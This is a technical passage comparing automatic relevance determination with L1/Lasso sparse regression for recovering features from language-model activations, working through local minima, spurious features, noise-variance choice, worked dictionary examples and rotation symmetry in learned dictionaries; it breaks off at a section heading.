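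Suppose the fit to (3, 4) starts with φ₁ and φ₂ active, as in the third row of the cost table. For φ₃, q² is 0.16 and s is 0.08, so it enters with a variance of 12.5. Because this leaves less for the others to explain, updating φ₁ and then φ₂ sets both of their variances to zero. The variance of φ₃ then rises to 24. φ₁ can't return because its q² of 0.014 is less than its s of 0.65, although it would have passed the test easily on its own.

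Tipping explains such exclusions geometrically. A feature that points well away from y would spread more probability at right angles to y than along it. Noise spreads probability equally in all directions, so it explains y better than the feature does.

This test does little to distinguish features that are nearly the same. If two columns of Φ are identical, the objective depends only on the sum of their variances, as Tipping points out, so every way of dividing that sum gives the same predictions. L1 has the same ambiguity, since splitting a coefficient between two identical features leaves the sum of absolute values unchanged.

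### Finding the variances

No formula gives all the variances at once, so every algorithm for ARD is iterative. The simplest is expectation maximisation (EM). It computes the posterior mean μᵢ and posterior variance vᵢ of each coefficient under the current γ, then sets

γᵢ = μᵢ² + vᵢ,

which is the expected value of xᵢ². EM never increases the cost, but it can be very slow. Take the single coefficient again with y = 0.9 and λ = 1, where the right variance is zero. Starting from γ = 1, EM reaches 0.70 after one update, 0.22 after ten and about 0.04 after a hundred. An older update due to MacKay sets γᵢ to μᵢ²/(1 − vᵢ/γᵢ) and reaches 0.02 after ten. Neither arrives at zero in a finite number of steps, so a program has to delete features whose variance falls below some tiny cutoff. Both updates also leave a variance of zero at zero, even where a positive value would lower the cost, and Wipf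 and Nagarajan therefore point out that neither is sure to find a local minimum.

Updating one variance at a time with Faul and Tipping's formula avoids both problems, because it produces exact zeros and can bring a deleted feature back. Ament and Gomes built an algorithm on this formula and showed that the algorithm becomes stepwise regression as the noise variance approaches zero. Stepwise regression repeatedly adds the feature that most reduces the error and removes features that contribute least.

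Wipf and Nagarajan's algorithm connects ARD directly to L1. The term log|Σ| is concave in the variances γ, so its tangent plane at the current γ lies on or above it everywhere. The algorithm replaces log|Σ| with this plane, which makes the cost convex and turns the problem into a Lasso with a different penalty weight for each feature.

1. Set zᵢ = 1 for every feature.
2. Find the x that minimises ‖y − Φx‖² + 2λ Σ √zᵢ |xᵢ|, and set γᵢ = |xᵢ|/√zᵢ.
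3. Recompute Σ, and set zᵢ = φᵢᵀΣ⁻¹φᵢ, which is the slope of log|Σ| with respect to γᵢ.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until γ stops changing, and take the posterior mean as the final x.

The first pass weights all features equally, so it is the ordinary Lasso. Later passes relax the penalty on strong features. For a single coefficient with y = 5 and λ = 1, successive passes give 4, 4.55, 4.70 and 4.76, converging to 4.8. The penalty on an inactive feature stays finite because zᵢ never exceeds ‖φᵢ‖²/λ, so a feature that the Lasso removes can come back in a later pass.

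Each pass lowers the ARD objective until the algorithm reaches a local minimum or, rarely, a saddle point. In Ament and Gomes's experiments, this algorithm was the only one that consistently did better than their own, though it took much more computation. When each input has its own variances, the algorithm has to solve several Lasso problems for every activation vector.

### ARD as a penalty on the coefficients

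The reweighting suggests that ARD might itself be penalised regression with an unusual penalty. Wipf and Nagarajan proved that it is. Their argument starts from an identity for the second term of the cost:

yᵀΣ⁻¹y = minₓ [ ‖y − Φx‖²/λ + Σ xᵢ²/γᵢ ].

The x that achieves this minimum is the posterior mean. Substituting the identity into the cost turns ARD into a joint minimisation over x and γ, and the order of a joint minimisation doesn't matter. Minimising over γ first leaves a problem in x alone, to minimise

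‖y − Φx‖² + λg(x), where g(x) = min_γ [ Σ xᵢ²/γᵢ + log|λI + ΦΓΦᵀ| ].

So the ARD coefficients are also a MAP estimate, with g as the penalty in place of the Lasso's sum of absolute values. This brings the two ways of using a prior from the coin example closer together, because averaging over the coefficients and tuning their variances gives the same answer as choosing the single best x under the right penalty. Many ordinary penalties can also be translated in the other direction. Wipf, Rao and Nagarajan explain in *Latent Variable Bayesian Models for Promoting Sparsity* that the priors behind the usual concave penalties can be written as a maximisation over Gaussians with adjustable variances.

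The shape of g therefore distinguishes ARD. The function is concave in each |xᵢ|, so each further increase in a coefficient adds less to the penalty than the one before. With one coefficient and λ = 1, g is close to 2|x| near zero and grows only like 2 log|x| when x is large. This shape gives ARD a threshold like L1's but makes it shrink strong features less.

Unlike a fixed concave penalty, the ARD penalty g also changes shape with the noise level λ. For orthogonal features of length one, g approaches a multiple of L0 as λ falls to zero and becomes more like L1 as λ grows. Wipf and Nagarajan show that in this case the ARD problem has no local minima besides the global one at any noise level, whereas the corresponding L0 problem with m features has 2ᵐ local minima.

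Lastly, g depends on the dictionary and in general does not split into one term per feature. In the four-feature example, when φ₃ is active with a variance of 24, the penalty weight 2λ√zᵢ is 1.62 for φ₁, 1.24 for φ₂ and 0.68 for φ₄. All three features are inactive, but φ₄ has a much lower weight because it points in nearly the same direction as φ₃. An L1 penalty would give all three the same weight. This coupling between features matters most for overcomplete dictionaries, where it can remove local minima that penalties with separate terms must have.

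The dependence on Φ also makes the lengths of its columns irrelevant. Doubling φᵢ and dividing γᵢ by four leaves Σ unchanged, so the feature contributes the same amount to the reconstruction. This rescaling therefore can't lower the ARD objective, although the Lasso on the first pass of the reweighted algorithm does depend on the column lengths.

Tipping considered averaging over the variances instead of the coefficients, with a flat prior on the log variances, and then finding the most probable x. This gives a penalty proportional to Σ log|xᵢ|, which has a separate term for each coefficient and does not depend on Φ or λ. The logarithm falls to minus infinity at zero, so the most probable value of a single coefficient is zero whatever y is. Tipping rejected this approach because the posterior usually has many local optima and its most probable point represents the distribution poorly.

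### Irrelevant features that survive

Because its threshold is only one noise standard deviation, ARD often keeps features that contribute nothing to y. If the features are orthogonal and of length one, the part of y along such a feature φᵢ is Gaussian noise with variance λ. ARD keeps the feature if this noise is larger than √λ in absolute value, which happens about 32% of the time.

In *Sparse Methods for Automatic Relevance Determination*, Rudy and Sapsis (2020) derived the exact probability of keeping an irrelevant feature, 1 − erf(1/√2), where erf is the error function. This probability does not depend on the noise variance. Reducing the noise shrinks the spurious coefficients, so the estimate of x still converges to the truth, but the number of spurious features stays the same because the threshold falls with the noise. Simulations with 250 orthogonal features, 25 of them relevant, agreed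 with the formula.

An activation vector with 512 entries can contain at most 512 orthogonal features. If all of them were irrelevant, ARD would keep about 162 on average, and an L1 penalty with its threshold at three noise standard deviations would keep about 1.4. If coefficients can't be negative, as in a ReLU autoencoder, only positive noise can activate a feature, so ARD's chance of keeping an irrelevant feature falls to about 16%. ARD would still keep about 81 irrelevant features, compared with about 0.7 for L1.

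However, L1 has this advantage only because its threshold was set at three standard deviations. With τ = √λ, it would keep the same 162 features as ARD. The higher threshold also makes L1 miss more true features. At a strength of two noise standard deviations, it would miss 84% of them, while ARD would miss 16%. ARD's weakness is that it sets its own threshold and sets it low. The marginal likelihood penalizes a coefficient's freedom to vary under a given variance, but not the choice of that variance after seeing the data. For the same reason, tuning the width of the prior on 250 spins of the coin would find a bias about a third of the time even if the coin were perfectly fair.

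MacKay had warned that maximising the marginal likelihood over many hyperparameters at once can give unrepresentative results. He considered it safe for his contest because he expected the relevances of the inputs to be roughly independent. The relevances of orthogonal features are completely independent, but the spurious features still appear because many features are tested and the test is lenient enough for some to pass by chance.

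ARD still keeps many irrelevant features when inputs share the variances. The best shared variance for an orthogonal feature is the average of its squared projections minus λ, or zero if that is negative. For an irrelevant feature, the average squared projection falls slightly above or below λ, so with 10,000 inputs ARD keeps the feature almost half the time. The variance it keeps is typically only about 1% of λ, and the coefficients are negligible. A small cutoff would remove most such features, but it could also remove rare true ones. For example, a feature that is active on one input in a thousand, with a strength of five noise standard deviations, has an average variance of 2.5% of λ.

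Rudy and Sapsis tested several remedies. One, variance inflation, runs ARD with αλ in place of λ, where α is greater than 1, which raises the threshold to √(αλ). With α = 9, the threshold is three noise standard deviations, and ARD keeps the same orthogonal features as the L1 penalty above but shrinks strong ones less. For λ = 1 and y = 10, the estimate is 9.1 under ARD and 7 under L1. A second remedy adds a prior that favours small variances. The others run ordinary ARD, delete doubtful features and repeat. The criterion for deletion is the size of a feature's coefficient, the posterior probability density of that coefficient at zero, or whether keeping the feature is worth an added L0 penalty.

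The table gives averages over 100 trials with 250 correlated features, of which 25 were relevant. Rudy and Sapsis chose each remedy's tuning parameter using the Akaike information criterion, a standard score that balances fit against the number of features.

| Method | Spurious features kept | True features missed |
|---|---|---|
| ARD | 65.4 | 2.2 |
| Variance inflation | 35.1 | 1.8 |
| Prior on the variances | 60.4 | 2.0 |
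| Deletion by coefficient size | 3.4 | 3.2 |
| Deletion by density at zero | 5.7 | 2.9 |
| Deletion by L0 penalty | 12.8 | 2.7 |

Deletion by coefficient size was the most effective, but it missed about one more feature. For orthogonal features, its false positives disappear as the noise goes to zero, because the spurious coefficients shrink below the fixed cutoff. But it still misses true features weaker than the cutoff. Deletion by density at zero adapts to the noise and avoids this problem. But every remedy brings back the kind of tuning parameter that ARD was supposed to avoid.

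### The noise variance

Even plain ARD needs a value for λ. Tipping estimates it together with the variances, by dividing the squared residual by the number of data points minus the effective number of fitted coefficients. This works when there are many more data points than active features, which is not the case for a single activation vector. With one coefficient, the cost depends only on λ + γ, so we cannot tell from y how much of its size is noise. With n orthogonal features and a separate set of variances for each input, the cost is lowest when λ is small enough for every feature to stay active. The researcher then has to supply λ separately, and it controls sparsity much as τ does for L1.

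A wrong λ also changes which features survive. ARD keeps an irrelevant feature 62% of the time if the true noise standard deviation along it is twice the assumed one, and 5% of the time if it is half the assumed one. Standard ARD assumes equal noise in every entry of y, but there is no strong reason to expect this for activations, where the "noise" is whatever the dictionary fails to capture.

*Joint Model and Data Sparsification via the Marginal Likelihood* (Timans, Möllenhoff and colleagues, 2026) replaces λ with a separate noise variance for each data point. For an activation vector, that would mean one for each entry. EM then sets each noise variance to the squared residual at that point plus the posterior variance of the model's prediction there. A point that the features cannot explain gets a large noise variance and loses its influence on the fit, just as an irrelevant feature gets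 a small prior variance.

They corrupted 10% of the target values in three regression data sets and compared the EM versions of the two models. Separate noise variances reduced the prediction error by 32%, 70% and 45%. The method weighted the data as if it were using about 91% to 92% of the points, close to the 90% that were clean. The method was less reliable for corrupted points with unusual inputs, because such points pull the fit towards themselves and so have small residuals.

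In simulations with known coefficients, separate noise variances also helped identify the relevant features, most of all when few features were relevant and few data points were corrupted. But these simulations had 500 data points and only 50 features. An overcomplete dictionary has more features than the activation vector has entries, so fitting one vector would require estimating a noise variance for each entry and a variance for each feature, which is more than twice as many variances as entries.

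## Where the two methods pick different features from a known dictionary

If the features in a dictionary are orthogonal, ARD and L1 with matching thresholds keep the same features and differ only in how much they shrink their coefficients. If the features overlap, the two methods can choose different ones, even when there is almost no noise and both choices fit the activation vector.

### One activation vector, two explanations

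The following example is an original calculation rather than one from the literature. The dictionary has five features of length one in four dimensions:

a = (0.4, 0.917, 0, 0)
b = (0.4, −0.917, 0, 0)
c₁ = (0.8, 0, 0.6, 0)
c₂ = (0.8, 0, −0.3, 0.52)
c₃ = (0.8, 0, −0.3, −0.52)

Suppose the network adds one unit of a to one unit of b. Their second entries cancel, so y = (0.8, 0, 0, 0). The last two entries of c₁, c₂ and c₃ also cancel when the three are added, so a third of a unit of each gives the same y. Every other exact fit uses all five features.

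L1 picks the three false features because their coefficients add up to 1, while those of the true pair add up to 2. No choice of τ fixes this, because a larger τ only shrinks the three coefficients together until they all reach zero.

### When L1 is sure to succeed

L1 recovers a set of linearly independent true features from a noiseless activation vector y if a certain vector v has an inner product strictly between −1 and 1 with every other feature in the dictionary. This v is the vector in the span of the true features whose inner product with each of them is 1 if that feature's coefficient is positive and −1 if it is negative. The condition works because vᵀy equals the sum of the true coefficients' absolute values, and an exact fit that uses any other feature needs a larger sum to reach the same vᵀy.

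For a + b, the vector v is (2.5, 0, 0, 0), and its inner product with each of c₁, c₂ and c₃ is 2. Per unit of penalty, these features contribute twice as much to reconstructing a + b as a and b do, so L1 selects them instead. For a − b, v is (0, 1.09, 0, 0), its inner product with all three is zero, and L1 succeeds. L1 fails on every mixture with positive amounts of both a and b, whatever their sizes, and succeeds whenever the two amounts have opposite signs. A sparse autoencoder with ReLU doesn't allow negative amounts.

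This test requires knowing the true features, so the general guarantees rely on properties of the whole dictionary. The simplest is coherence, μ, the largest absolute inner product between two different features of length one. A classical result is that L1 recovers any set of fewer than ½(1 + 1/μ) active features. In the example, a and b have an inner product of −0.68, so the guarantee covers only one active feature. *Sparse and spurious* (2014) notes that many such results contain the factor kμ/(1 − 2kμ), where k is the number of active features. This factor grows without limit as k approaches 1/(2μ).

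These conditions are strict. A dictionary of 4,096 features in 512 dimensions must have a coherence of at least 0.041, however well the features are spread out, so the classical guarantee covers at most 12 active features. The restricted isometry property is a weaker requirement that every small group of columns be close to orthonormal. Wipf and Wu explain in *Dual-Space Analysis of the Sparse Linear Model* that L1 has the same solution as L0 when this property holds, but that many practical dictionaries grossly violate it. All these conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and L1 can work well even when they are not met.

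### What ARD prefers depends on the noise

The table gives the ARD cost from the previous section for both explanations of a + b. It uses the best variances for each set of features, with equal variances within each set.

| Noise variance λ | Cost of a and b | Cost of c₁, c₂ and c₃ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | −12.4 | −11.1 |
| 0.01 | −7.9 | −8.6 |

ARD favours the true pair at the lower noise level and the three false features at the higher one. The switch happens at a λ of about 0.0043, where the expected squared length of the noise is only 2.7% of the squared length of y.

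Both effects come from log|Σ|. A set of k independent features leaves n − k directions that contain only noise under the model, and each adds log λ to log|Σ|. The true pair leaves two such directions and the three false features leave one. As λ approaches zero, log λ falls without limit, so ARD eventually picks the set with fewer features. At higher noise levels, the sizes of the coefficients matter more. The false features have coefficients of 1/3, so they need variances of only about 1/9, compared with about 1 for the true pair. These smaller variances also lower log|Σ|.

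Like ARD, some other methods have a lower objective for the true pair than for the false features. The penalty Σ|xᵢ|⁰·², which p-annealing reaches at the end of training, is 2 for the true pair and 2.41 for the false features. An exhaustive search for the best fit with k = 2 would also find the true pair. Any advantage ARD has over these methods must therefore come from its minimum being easier to find.

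### Starting from the L1 answer

Even at λ = 0.001, where ARD favours the true pair, the reweighted algorithm from the previous section does not find it. Its first pass, the Lasso, selects the three false features. These have no component along the second dimension, so Σ contains only noise there. Since a and b point mostly along that dimension, their penalty weights rise to about 29, while the weights on the false features are about 1.7. The weighted penalty is then 58 for the true pair and 1.7 for the false features. Later passes change nothing important.

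This is a local minimum of the ARD cost, not a fault of one algorithm. Faul and Tipping's test also keeps both a and b out of the model, because q² is about 2.2 for each, far below their s of about 840. If the algorithm starts at the true pair, it also stays there.

The outcome changes when the coefficients are unequal. The table compares a + b with a + 0.2b, both at λ = 0.001.

| | a + b | a + 0.2b |
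|---|---|---|
| L1 answer (approximate) | 0.33 of each c | 0.8 of a, 0.07 of each c |
| Next weights on a, b and each c | 29, 29, 1.7 | 1.1, 2.5, 3.8 |
| Weighted penalty of the true pair | 58 | 1.62 |
| Weighted penalty of the L1 answer | 1.7 | 1.66 |

For a + 0.2b, the L1 solution uses four features, which together span all four dimensions. No feature gets a very large weight, and the second pass moves to the true pair. In the noiseless limit, repeated passes recover the pair whenever the smaller coefficient is less than half the larger, while L1 fails in all these cases.

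Wipf and Nagarajan, in *Sparse Estimation Using General Likelihoods and Non-Factorial Priors*, proved two general results for noiseless data. First, a further pass of reweighting never increases the number of active features, so the final answer is at least as sparse as L1's. Second, suppose every n columns of the dictionary are linearly independent and L1 fails on some activation with fewer than (n + 1)/2 active features. Then L1 also fails, but reweighting succeeds, on other activations with the same active features and signs. The example satisfies both conditions, and a + 0.2b is one of these other activations.

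The paper calls this uniform superiority over the Lasso. That is accurate for the number of active features, but a solution at least as sparse as the Lasso's can still be wrong, and the result does not show how often reweighting helps. Wipf and Wu later wrote that it remained unclear when ARD's standard weights guarantee an improvement.

They proved a stronger guarantee for a modified set of weights. Take a dictionary on which L1 recovers any d active features, and replace every column with a cluster of nearly identical ones. L1 may now fail because the columns in each cluster are highly correlated. Reweighting with the modified weights recovers the exact coefficients if the active features belong to at most d clusters, those clusters contain at most n columns in total, and the coefficients within each active cluster do not add up to zero. The clusters must also be tight enough, and every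 set of n columns must still be linearly independent.

### Fewer local minima, but not none

The main theoretical argument for ARD rests on both its global minimum and its number of local minima. As λ falls to zero, the global minimum of the ARD problem is the sparsest exact fit, provided that sparsest fit is unique. If every n columns of the dictionary are linearly independent, any exact fit with fewer than (n + 1)/2 features is the unique sparsest one, because two different fits that sparse could not both be exact. When L activation vectors share the same active features, *Sparse Signal Recovery with Temporally Correlated Source Vectors Using Sparse Bayesian Learning* (2011) extends the limit to (n + L)/2.

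L1 lacks this property, as the a + b example shows. A penalty with a separate term for each coefficient can have it only if the penalty rises infinitely steeply from zero. Otherwise, for some dictionary and activation, several small coefficients receive a lower total penalty than a few large ones. But such a steep penalty discourages the use of any feature that is currently inactive, which creates many local minima. The number of these minima grows combinatorially with the number of candidate features, as Wipf and Rao note in *ℓ₀-norm Minimization for Basis Selection*.

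In *A New View of Automatic Relevance Determination*, Wipf and Nagarajan proved that, for an overcomplete dictionary without noise, no penalty that adds up a separate term for each feature can both keep the sparsest fit as its global minimum in every case and have fewer local minima than ARD. With m features in n dimensions, penalties of this kind that meet the first condition have between C(m − 1, n) + 1 and C(m, n) local minima, where C(m, n) is the number of ways to choose n features from m. For 4,096 features in 512 dimensions, C(m, n) is more than 10⁶⁰⁰. ARD usually has far fewer local minima than these penalties.

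The activation a + 0.2b shows the difference. It has three exact fits with at most four features: the true pair, a with the three c features, and b with the three c features. A penalty that rises infinitely steeply from zero has a local minimum at each fit. In the noiseless limit, ARD has only one local minimum, at the true pair. But ARD offers no advantage for a + b, where both kinds of penalty have two local minima.

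Wipf and Nagarajan also plotted the penalty Σ|xᵢ|⁰·⁰¹ and the ARD penalty for a random dictionary of 11 features in 10 dimensions, with nine active features. Σ|xᵢ|⁰·⁰¹ had many local minima along the line of coefficients that fit the data exactly. The ARD penalty was smoother and lacked most of them. Both penalties were lowest at the true coefficients.

In *Sparse Estimation with Structured Dictionaries*, Wipf considered dictionaries with arbitrary correlations, again without noise and with every n columns linearly independent. He showed that for any set of fewer than n active features and any choice of signs, the true solution is the only minimum of the ARD problem for some range of coefficient sizes. He also showed that for any fixed penalty that adds a separate term for each coefficient, as L1 does, there is a dictionary, a set of active features and a choice of signs for which the penalty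 fails whatever the coefficient sizes.

High coherence can give separate penalties several local minima even if only one feature is active. Wipf found that when there is one more feature than dimensions, this can happen with a concave penalty once the ratio of its steepest to its shallowest slope exceeds a limit. The limit approaches 1 as another feature becomes similar to the active one. ARD has no false local minima in this case, and neither does L1, because it is convex. In practice, reweighted L1 methods solve this problem on their first pass.

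In the abstract of *Latent Variable Bayesian Models for Promoting Sparsity*, Wipf and colleagues conclude that any appropriate descent method is guaranteed to find the sparsest solution. This guarantee can hold only under conditions that remove all the false minima, and those conditions involve the relative sizes of the true coefficients, which researchers do not know in advance.

### Several activations at once

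Sharing variances across inputs can remove the local minimum that traps ARD on a + b. If a second activation vector is a − b = (0, 1.83, 0, 0), no combination of the three c features can produce it, because they have no component along the second dimension. The coefficients of a across the two inputs are (1, 1) and those of b are (1, −1), and the inner product of these two vectors is zero.

Wipf proved that ARD with shared variances has no false local minima if there is no noise, every n columns of the dictionary Φ are linearly independent, the inputs together use fewer than n features, and the inner products between different features' coefficients across inputs are small enough. When these inner products are zero, the average of yyᵀ over the inputs equals ΦΓΦᵀ at the true variances, so moving straight towards the true variances from any other setting lowers the objective that ARD minimizes.

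The corresponding extension of L1 is the group Lasso, which penalises the length of each feature's row of coefficients, so a feature tends to be active on all inputs or none. It still fails to select the true pair for these two activation vectors, because the pair has a penalty of 2.83 and a mixture of all five features has a lower penalty of 2.73.

The condition on inner products is harder to meet when coefficients cannot be negative, because the inner product of two features' coefficients is then zero only if the features never occur together. A large and varied sample of text may also involve more features than the activations have dimensions, which would exceed the limit of n.

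### Rescaling features and activations

When every feature has length one, L1's choice depends on the units of the activation vector. In the example, we can multiply the last two entries of every feature by four and then rescale the features to length one. The activation a + b does not change because its last two entries are zero. But the three c features were 2.53 units long before the rescaling, so their coefficients now add up to 2.53. The coefficients of the true pair still add up to 2, so L1 now picks the true features.

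Wipf showed that, without noise, multiplying the dictionary and the activation vectors by the same invertible matrix and rescaling each feature by any nonzero amount leaves the minima of the ARD problem unchanged, apart from a matching change in the coefficients. The matrix alone doesn't affect L1 either, as long as the features are not rescaled afterwards. If only the lengths of the features have changed, setting them back to length one restores the original L1 problem. This fails when both changes occur, because the matrix also alters the lengths.

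With noise, rescaling individual features still doesn't affect ARD, but stretching the activation space can. Stretching the space also stretches the noise, so a model that still assumes equal noise in every direction is solving a different problem. At λ = 0.01, stretching the last two dimensions by four raises the ARD objective for the three false features from −8.6 to −3.3, while the true pair stays at −7.9, so ARD also switches, from the false features to the true pair. Activation vectors have no obviously correct scale for each direction, so the choice of scale can affect both methods.

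### Simulations with correlated dictionaries

The theorems prove that ARD can do better, but measuring how often it does requires experiments. Wipf ran two noiseless simulations in which the dictionary was given.

One experiment used a dictionary from brain imaging, in which each column describes how activity at one place in the brain affects sensors near the scalp. The sensors are close together, so their readings are strongly correlated, and activity deep in the brain affects them much less than activity near its surface. Wipf ran 200 trials at each level of sparsity, from 10 to 50 active features. For each trial, he chose 50 sensors and 100 locations at random and generated five activation vectors with the same active features. ARD recovered the true coefficients more often than either the group Lasso or a concave log penalty that Wipf had often found to be nearly the best of its kind.

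Wipf also ran the competing methods with a transformed dictionary, whose features had length one and whose rows were uncorrelated and equal in length. This helped them considerably, but ARD still did better. Its remaining advantage presumably came from correlations between the features, which this transformation cannot remove.

The other simulation controlled those correlations directly. Wipf generated random dictionaries of 100 features in 50 dimensions, then mixed the features in groups of four with random positive weights, so that two features in a group typically had an inner product of roughly 0.75. Each activation vector had 10 to 25 active features. ARD succeeded about as often with the correlated dictionaries as with the original ones, while the competing method, an iteratively reweighted L1 with a log penalty, did much worse with the correlated ones. This method is a stronger baseline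 than the Lasso because it starts from the L1 answer and does at least as well.

Sparse autoencoders usually require non-negative coefficients, and Wipf and Nagarajan tested that case with 1,000 random dictionaries of 256 features in 100 dimensions. Each activation vector had 60 active features, which is far from sparse for 100 dimensions. Non-negative L1 never recovered the true coefficients. Reweighting succeeded in many trials, and after ten passes the ARD versions did better than the log penalty. But another penalty that depends on the dictionary improved fastest, and Wipf and Nagarajan did not derive it from a Bayesian model. The benefit may come from letting the penalty depend on the dictionary rather than from Bayesian averaging.

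### Comparisons with noise

In *Convex vs Non-Convex Estimators for Regression and Sparse Estimation*, Aravkin, Burke and colleagues (2014) compared ARD with the group Lasso on noisy data. Each of their 1,000 runs had 100 data points and 40 coefficients in ten groups of four, with one ARD variance per group. On average, seven of the ten groups were irrelevant. The noise variance was 1/25 of the noiseless output's variance, and the methods used an estimate of it. One experiment used independent random features and another used correlated ones.

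They also tested penalised ARD, which adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the variances, much like the prior on the variances that Rudy and Sapsis tried. They used cross-validation to set the strengths of this penalty and the group Lasso penalty.

| | ARD | Penalised ARD | Group Lasso |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative error, independent features | 0.097 | 0.090 | 0.138 |
| Relative error, correlated features | 0.151 | 0.144 | 0.197 |
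| Irrelevant groups removed, independent features | 66.7% | 74.5% | 35.5% |
| Irrelevant groups removed, correlated features | 66.6% | 74.6% | 39.7% |

Both versions of ARD had a smaller relative error than the group Lasso in more than 900 of the 1,000 runs. Relative error is the length of the error in the coefficients divided by the length of the true coefficient vector. With independent features, ARD kept about 2.3 irrelevant groups per run, and the group Lasso kept 4.5. The results do not include how often each method dropped a relevant group.

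Aravkin and colleagues attribute the difference to a conflict between sparsity and shrinkage. A penalty weak enough to keep the relevant coefficients accurate is too weak to remove the irrelevant ones. In a small example with one relevant and one irrelevant feature, the group Lasso needed a penalty weight of more than 20 to drop the irrelevant feature, while penalised ARD needed more than 5. Plain ARD, with a weight of zero, kept the feature. In *Bayesian Masking*, Kondo, Maeda and Hayashi (2015) restate that L1 shrinks more than ARD when ARD has correctly removed the unnecessary feature.

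ARD compares less well with L1 when there is a lot of data. Aravkin and colleagues showed that ARD keeps some irrelevant groups of features no matter how much data it has, and Rudy and Sapsis later found the same for single features. With orthogonal features, ARD removes an irrelevant group of four only about 59% of the time. As the number of data points grows without limit, L1 can remove every irrelevant feature if its penalty weight grows faster than the square root of that number, though overlapping features must also pass a test like the one with v. For a single activation vector, however, the data points are its n entries, so researchers cannot collect more.

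These results do not show that either method is better for every known dictionary. The evidence for ARD is strongest when features are highly correlated, noise is low and the true coefficients differ greatly in size. The noisy comparison also favours ARD, but it used 100 data points for 40 coefficients, so its dictionary was not overcomplete.

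## What changes when the dictionary is learned

The guarantees for ARD in the previous section assume a known dictionary. For a language model, a method has to learn the columns of Φ while it estimates the coefficients. This affects ARD more than L1, because ARD with shared variances can no longer identify the true directions.

### Rotated dictionaries fit equally well

With shared variances, the ARD cost depends on the dictionary only through the covariance Σ = λI + ΦΓΦᵀ. Let A stand for ΦΓ^½, the dictionary with each column multiplied by the square root of its variance, so that ΦΓΦᵀ = AAᵀ. Now replace A with AR, where R is any m × m rotation matrix. Rotation matrices satisfy RRᵀ = I, so

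(AR)(AR)ᵀ = ARRᵀAᵀ = AAᵀ.

The columns of AR are linear combinations of the columns of A. Dividing each column of AR by its length gives a new dictionary, and the squared lengths are the new variances. The new model gives every activation vector the same probability as the old one, so no amount of data can distinguish the two models.

Suppose each input activates exactly one of two features from the earlier two-dimensional dictionary, (1, 0) or (0.6, 0.8), with a coefficient of 5 or −5. The activation vectors are then (5, 0), (−5, 0), (3, 4) and (−3, −4). A plot of these vectors would show two lines, one along each feature, so the features would be easy to guess. But ARD with shared variances uses the data only through the average of yyᵀ. If all four vectors are equally common, this average is the matrix with rows (17, 6) and (6, 8), which all three dictionaries in the table reproduce exactly.

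| Features | Variances | Average sum of absolute coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) | 12.5 and 12.5 | 5 |
| (0.92, 0.38) and (−0.18, 0.98) | 19.7 and 5.3 | 6.67 |
| (0.89, 0.45) and (−0.45, 0.89) | 20 and 5 | 6.71 |

ARD gives the dictionaries the same score, while the L1 penalty is lower for the true features. No other dictionary with features of length one can have a lower L1 penalty on these vectors, because the absolute values of the coefficients add up to at least the length of y, which is 5.

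The symmetry comes from the Gaussian prior. If independent Gaussian coefficients have equal variances, rotating them gives independent Gaussian coefficients again, but Laplace coefficients don't have this property. The problem doesn't show up when the dictionary is known, because the candidates are limited to a fixed list of directions.

The same argument shows that shared-variance ARD never needs an overcomplete dictionary. ΦΓΦᵀ is a symmetric matrix with n rows, so its n eigenvectors, with the eigenvalues as variances, reproduce it however many columns Φ had. For a layer of 512 neurons, 512 orthogonal features are always enough. That dictionary would be far smaller than a typical autoencoder's, but we couldn't infer from its size how many features the network uses.

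### Bayesian PCA

The eigenvector solution is principal component analysis (PCA), which describes data by the orthogonal directions along which they vary most. For a given noise variance λ, the best dictionary consists of the eigenvectors of the average of yyᵀ, and each feature's variance is its eigenvalue minus λ, or zero if that difference is negative. In the example with λ = 1, the variances are 19 and 4.

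The rotation problem is well known in probabilistic PCA. *On the Consistency of Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Probabilistic Principal Component Analysis* (2023) has to treat all rotations of a solution as a single point to prove that the estimates converge to the truth. *Rotation Invariant Householder Parameterization for Bayesian PCA* (2019) notes that the arbitrary rotation causes trouble when later analysis of the coefficients is sensitive to it. Interpretability work is sensitive to it because researchers read the features one at a time.

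*Bayesian PCA* (Bishop, 1999) applied ARD to the dictionary instead of the coefficients. Lengthening a column has the same effect as increasing the variance of its coefficient, so Bishop fixed the variance of every coefficient at one and gave the entries of each column a Gaussian prior, with one variance per column. Columns that the data do not support shrink to zero.

In one test, Bishop ran Bayesian PCA on 300 points in ten dimensions, with a standard deviation of 1 in three directions and 0.5 in the other seven, and it kept three columns. In another, with only 20 points and five directions of significant variance, it kept 5.2 columns on average and predicted new data almost as well as a model with the best fixed number of columns, five. This pruning works when data are scarce, but Bishop expects the number of columns to approach its maximum, one less than the number of dimensions, as the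 number of points grows. With the 8 billion activation vectors that Bricken and colleagues recorded, Bayesian PCA would probably remove few of the 511 possible columns.

Bishop's prior favours rotations that put the columns at right angles, whether or not those columns are the true features. His simplified update sets each prior variance to the mean squared entry of its column, which amounts to penalising the sum of the logarithms of the column lengths. Among rotations that fit equally well, the prior therefore favours the one whose column lengths have the smallest product, and that product is smallest when the columns are at right angles. In the table, the product of the two variances is 156 for the true features, about 104 for the second dictionary and 100 for the principal components, so the prior favours the true features least.

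### A set of variances for every input

Per-input variances make the sparsity adaptive and also remove the rotation symmetry, because a replacement dictionary must reproduce a different matrix ΦΓΦᵀ for each input. In the example, the vector (5, 0) needs a positive variance only for the feature (1, 0), so its matrix is nonzero only along that direction. Any dictionary that reproduces this matrix must have a feature pointing the same way. The vector (3, 4) fixes the other feature in the same way.

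ARD takes much more computation than an autoencoder's encoder. With 4,096 features and 8 billion activation vectors, ARD would have to fit about 33 trillion variances, and fit them again whenever the dictionary changed. For each activation vector, the reweighted algorithm from earlier computes φᵢᵀΣ⁻¹φᵢ for every feature at every iteration, which takes about n²m multiplications per iteration. The encoder takes about nm, one for each entry of its weight matrix. At a width of 512, this is about a billion multiplications against two million, so a single iteration of ARD takes about 512 times as many multiplications as the encoder's whole computation.

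An algorithm can avoid some of this computation by starting with no active features and adding them one at a time. Each addition changes Σ by a single term, so updating the scores of all the other features takes only about nm multiplications. But the algorithm still needs at least one such step for every active feature on every token.

Speeds for orthogonal matching pursuit, a simpler method than automatic relevance determination, give an idea of the practical difference. It adds one feature at a time and refits the coefficients after each addition, without estimating variances. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports about 13,000 tokens per second for matching pursuit and 1.8 million for a trained encoder on one graphics card. At those speeds, processing 8 billion activation vectors once would take about a week with matching pursuit and 74 minutes with the encoder.

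### Features that occur together

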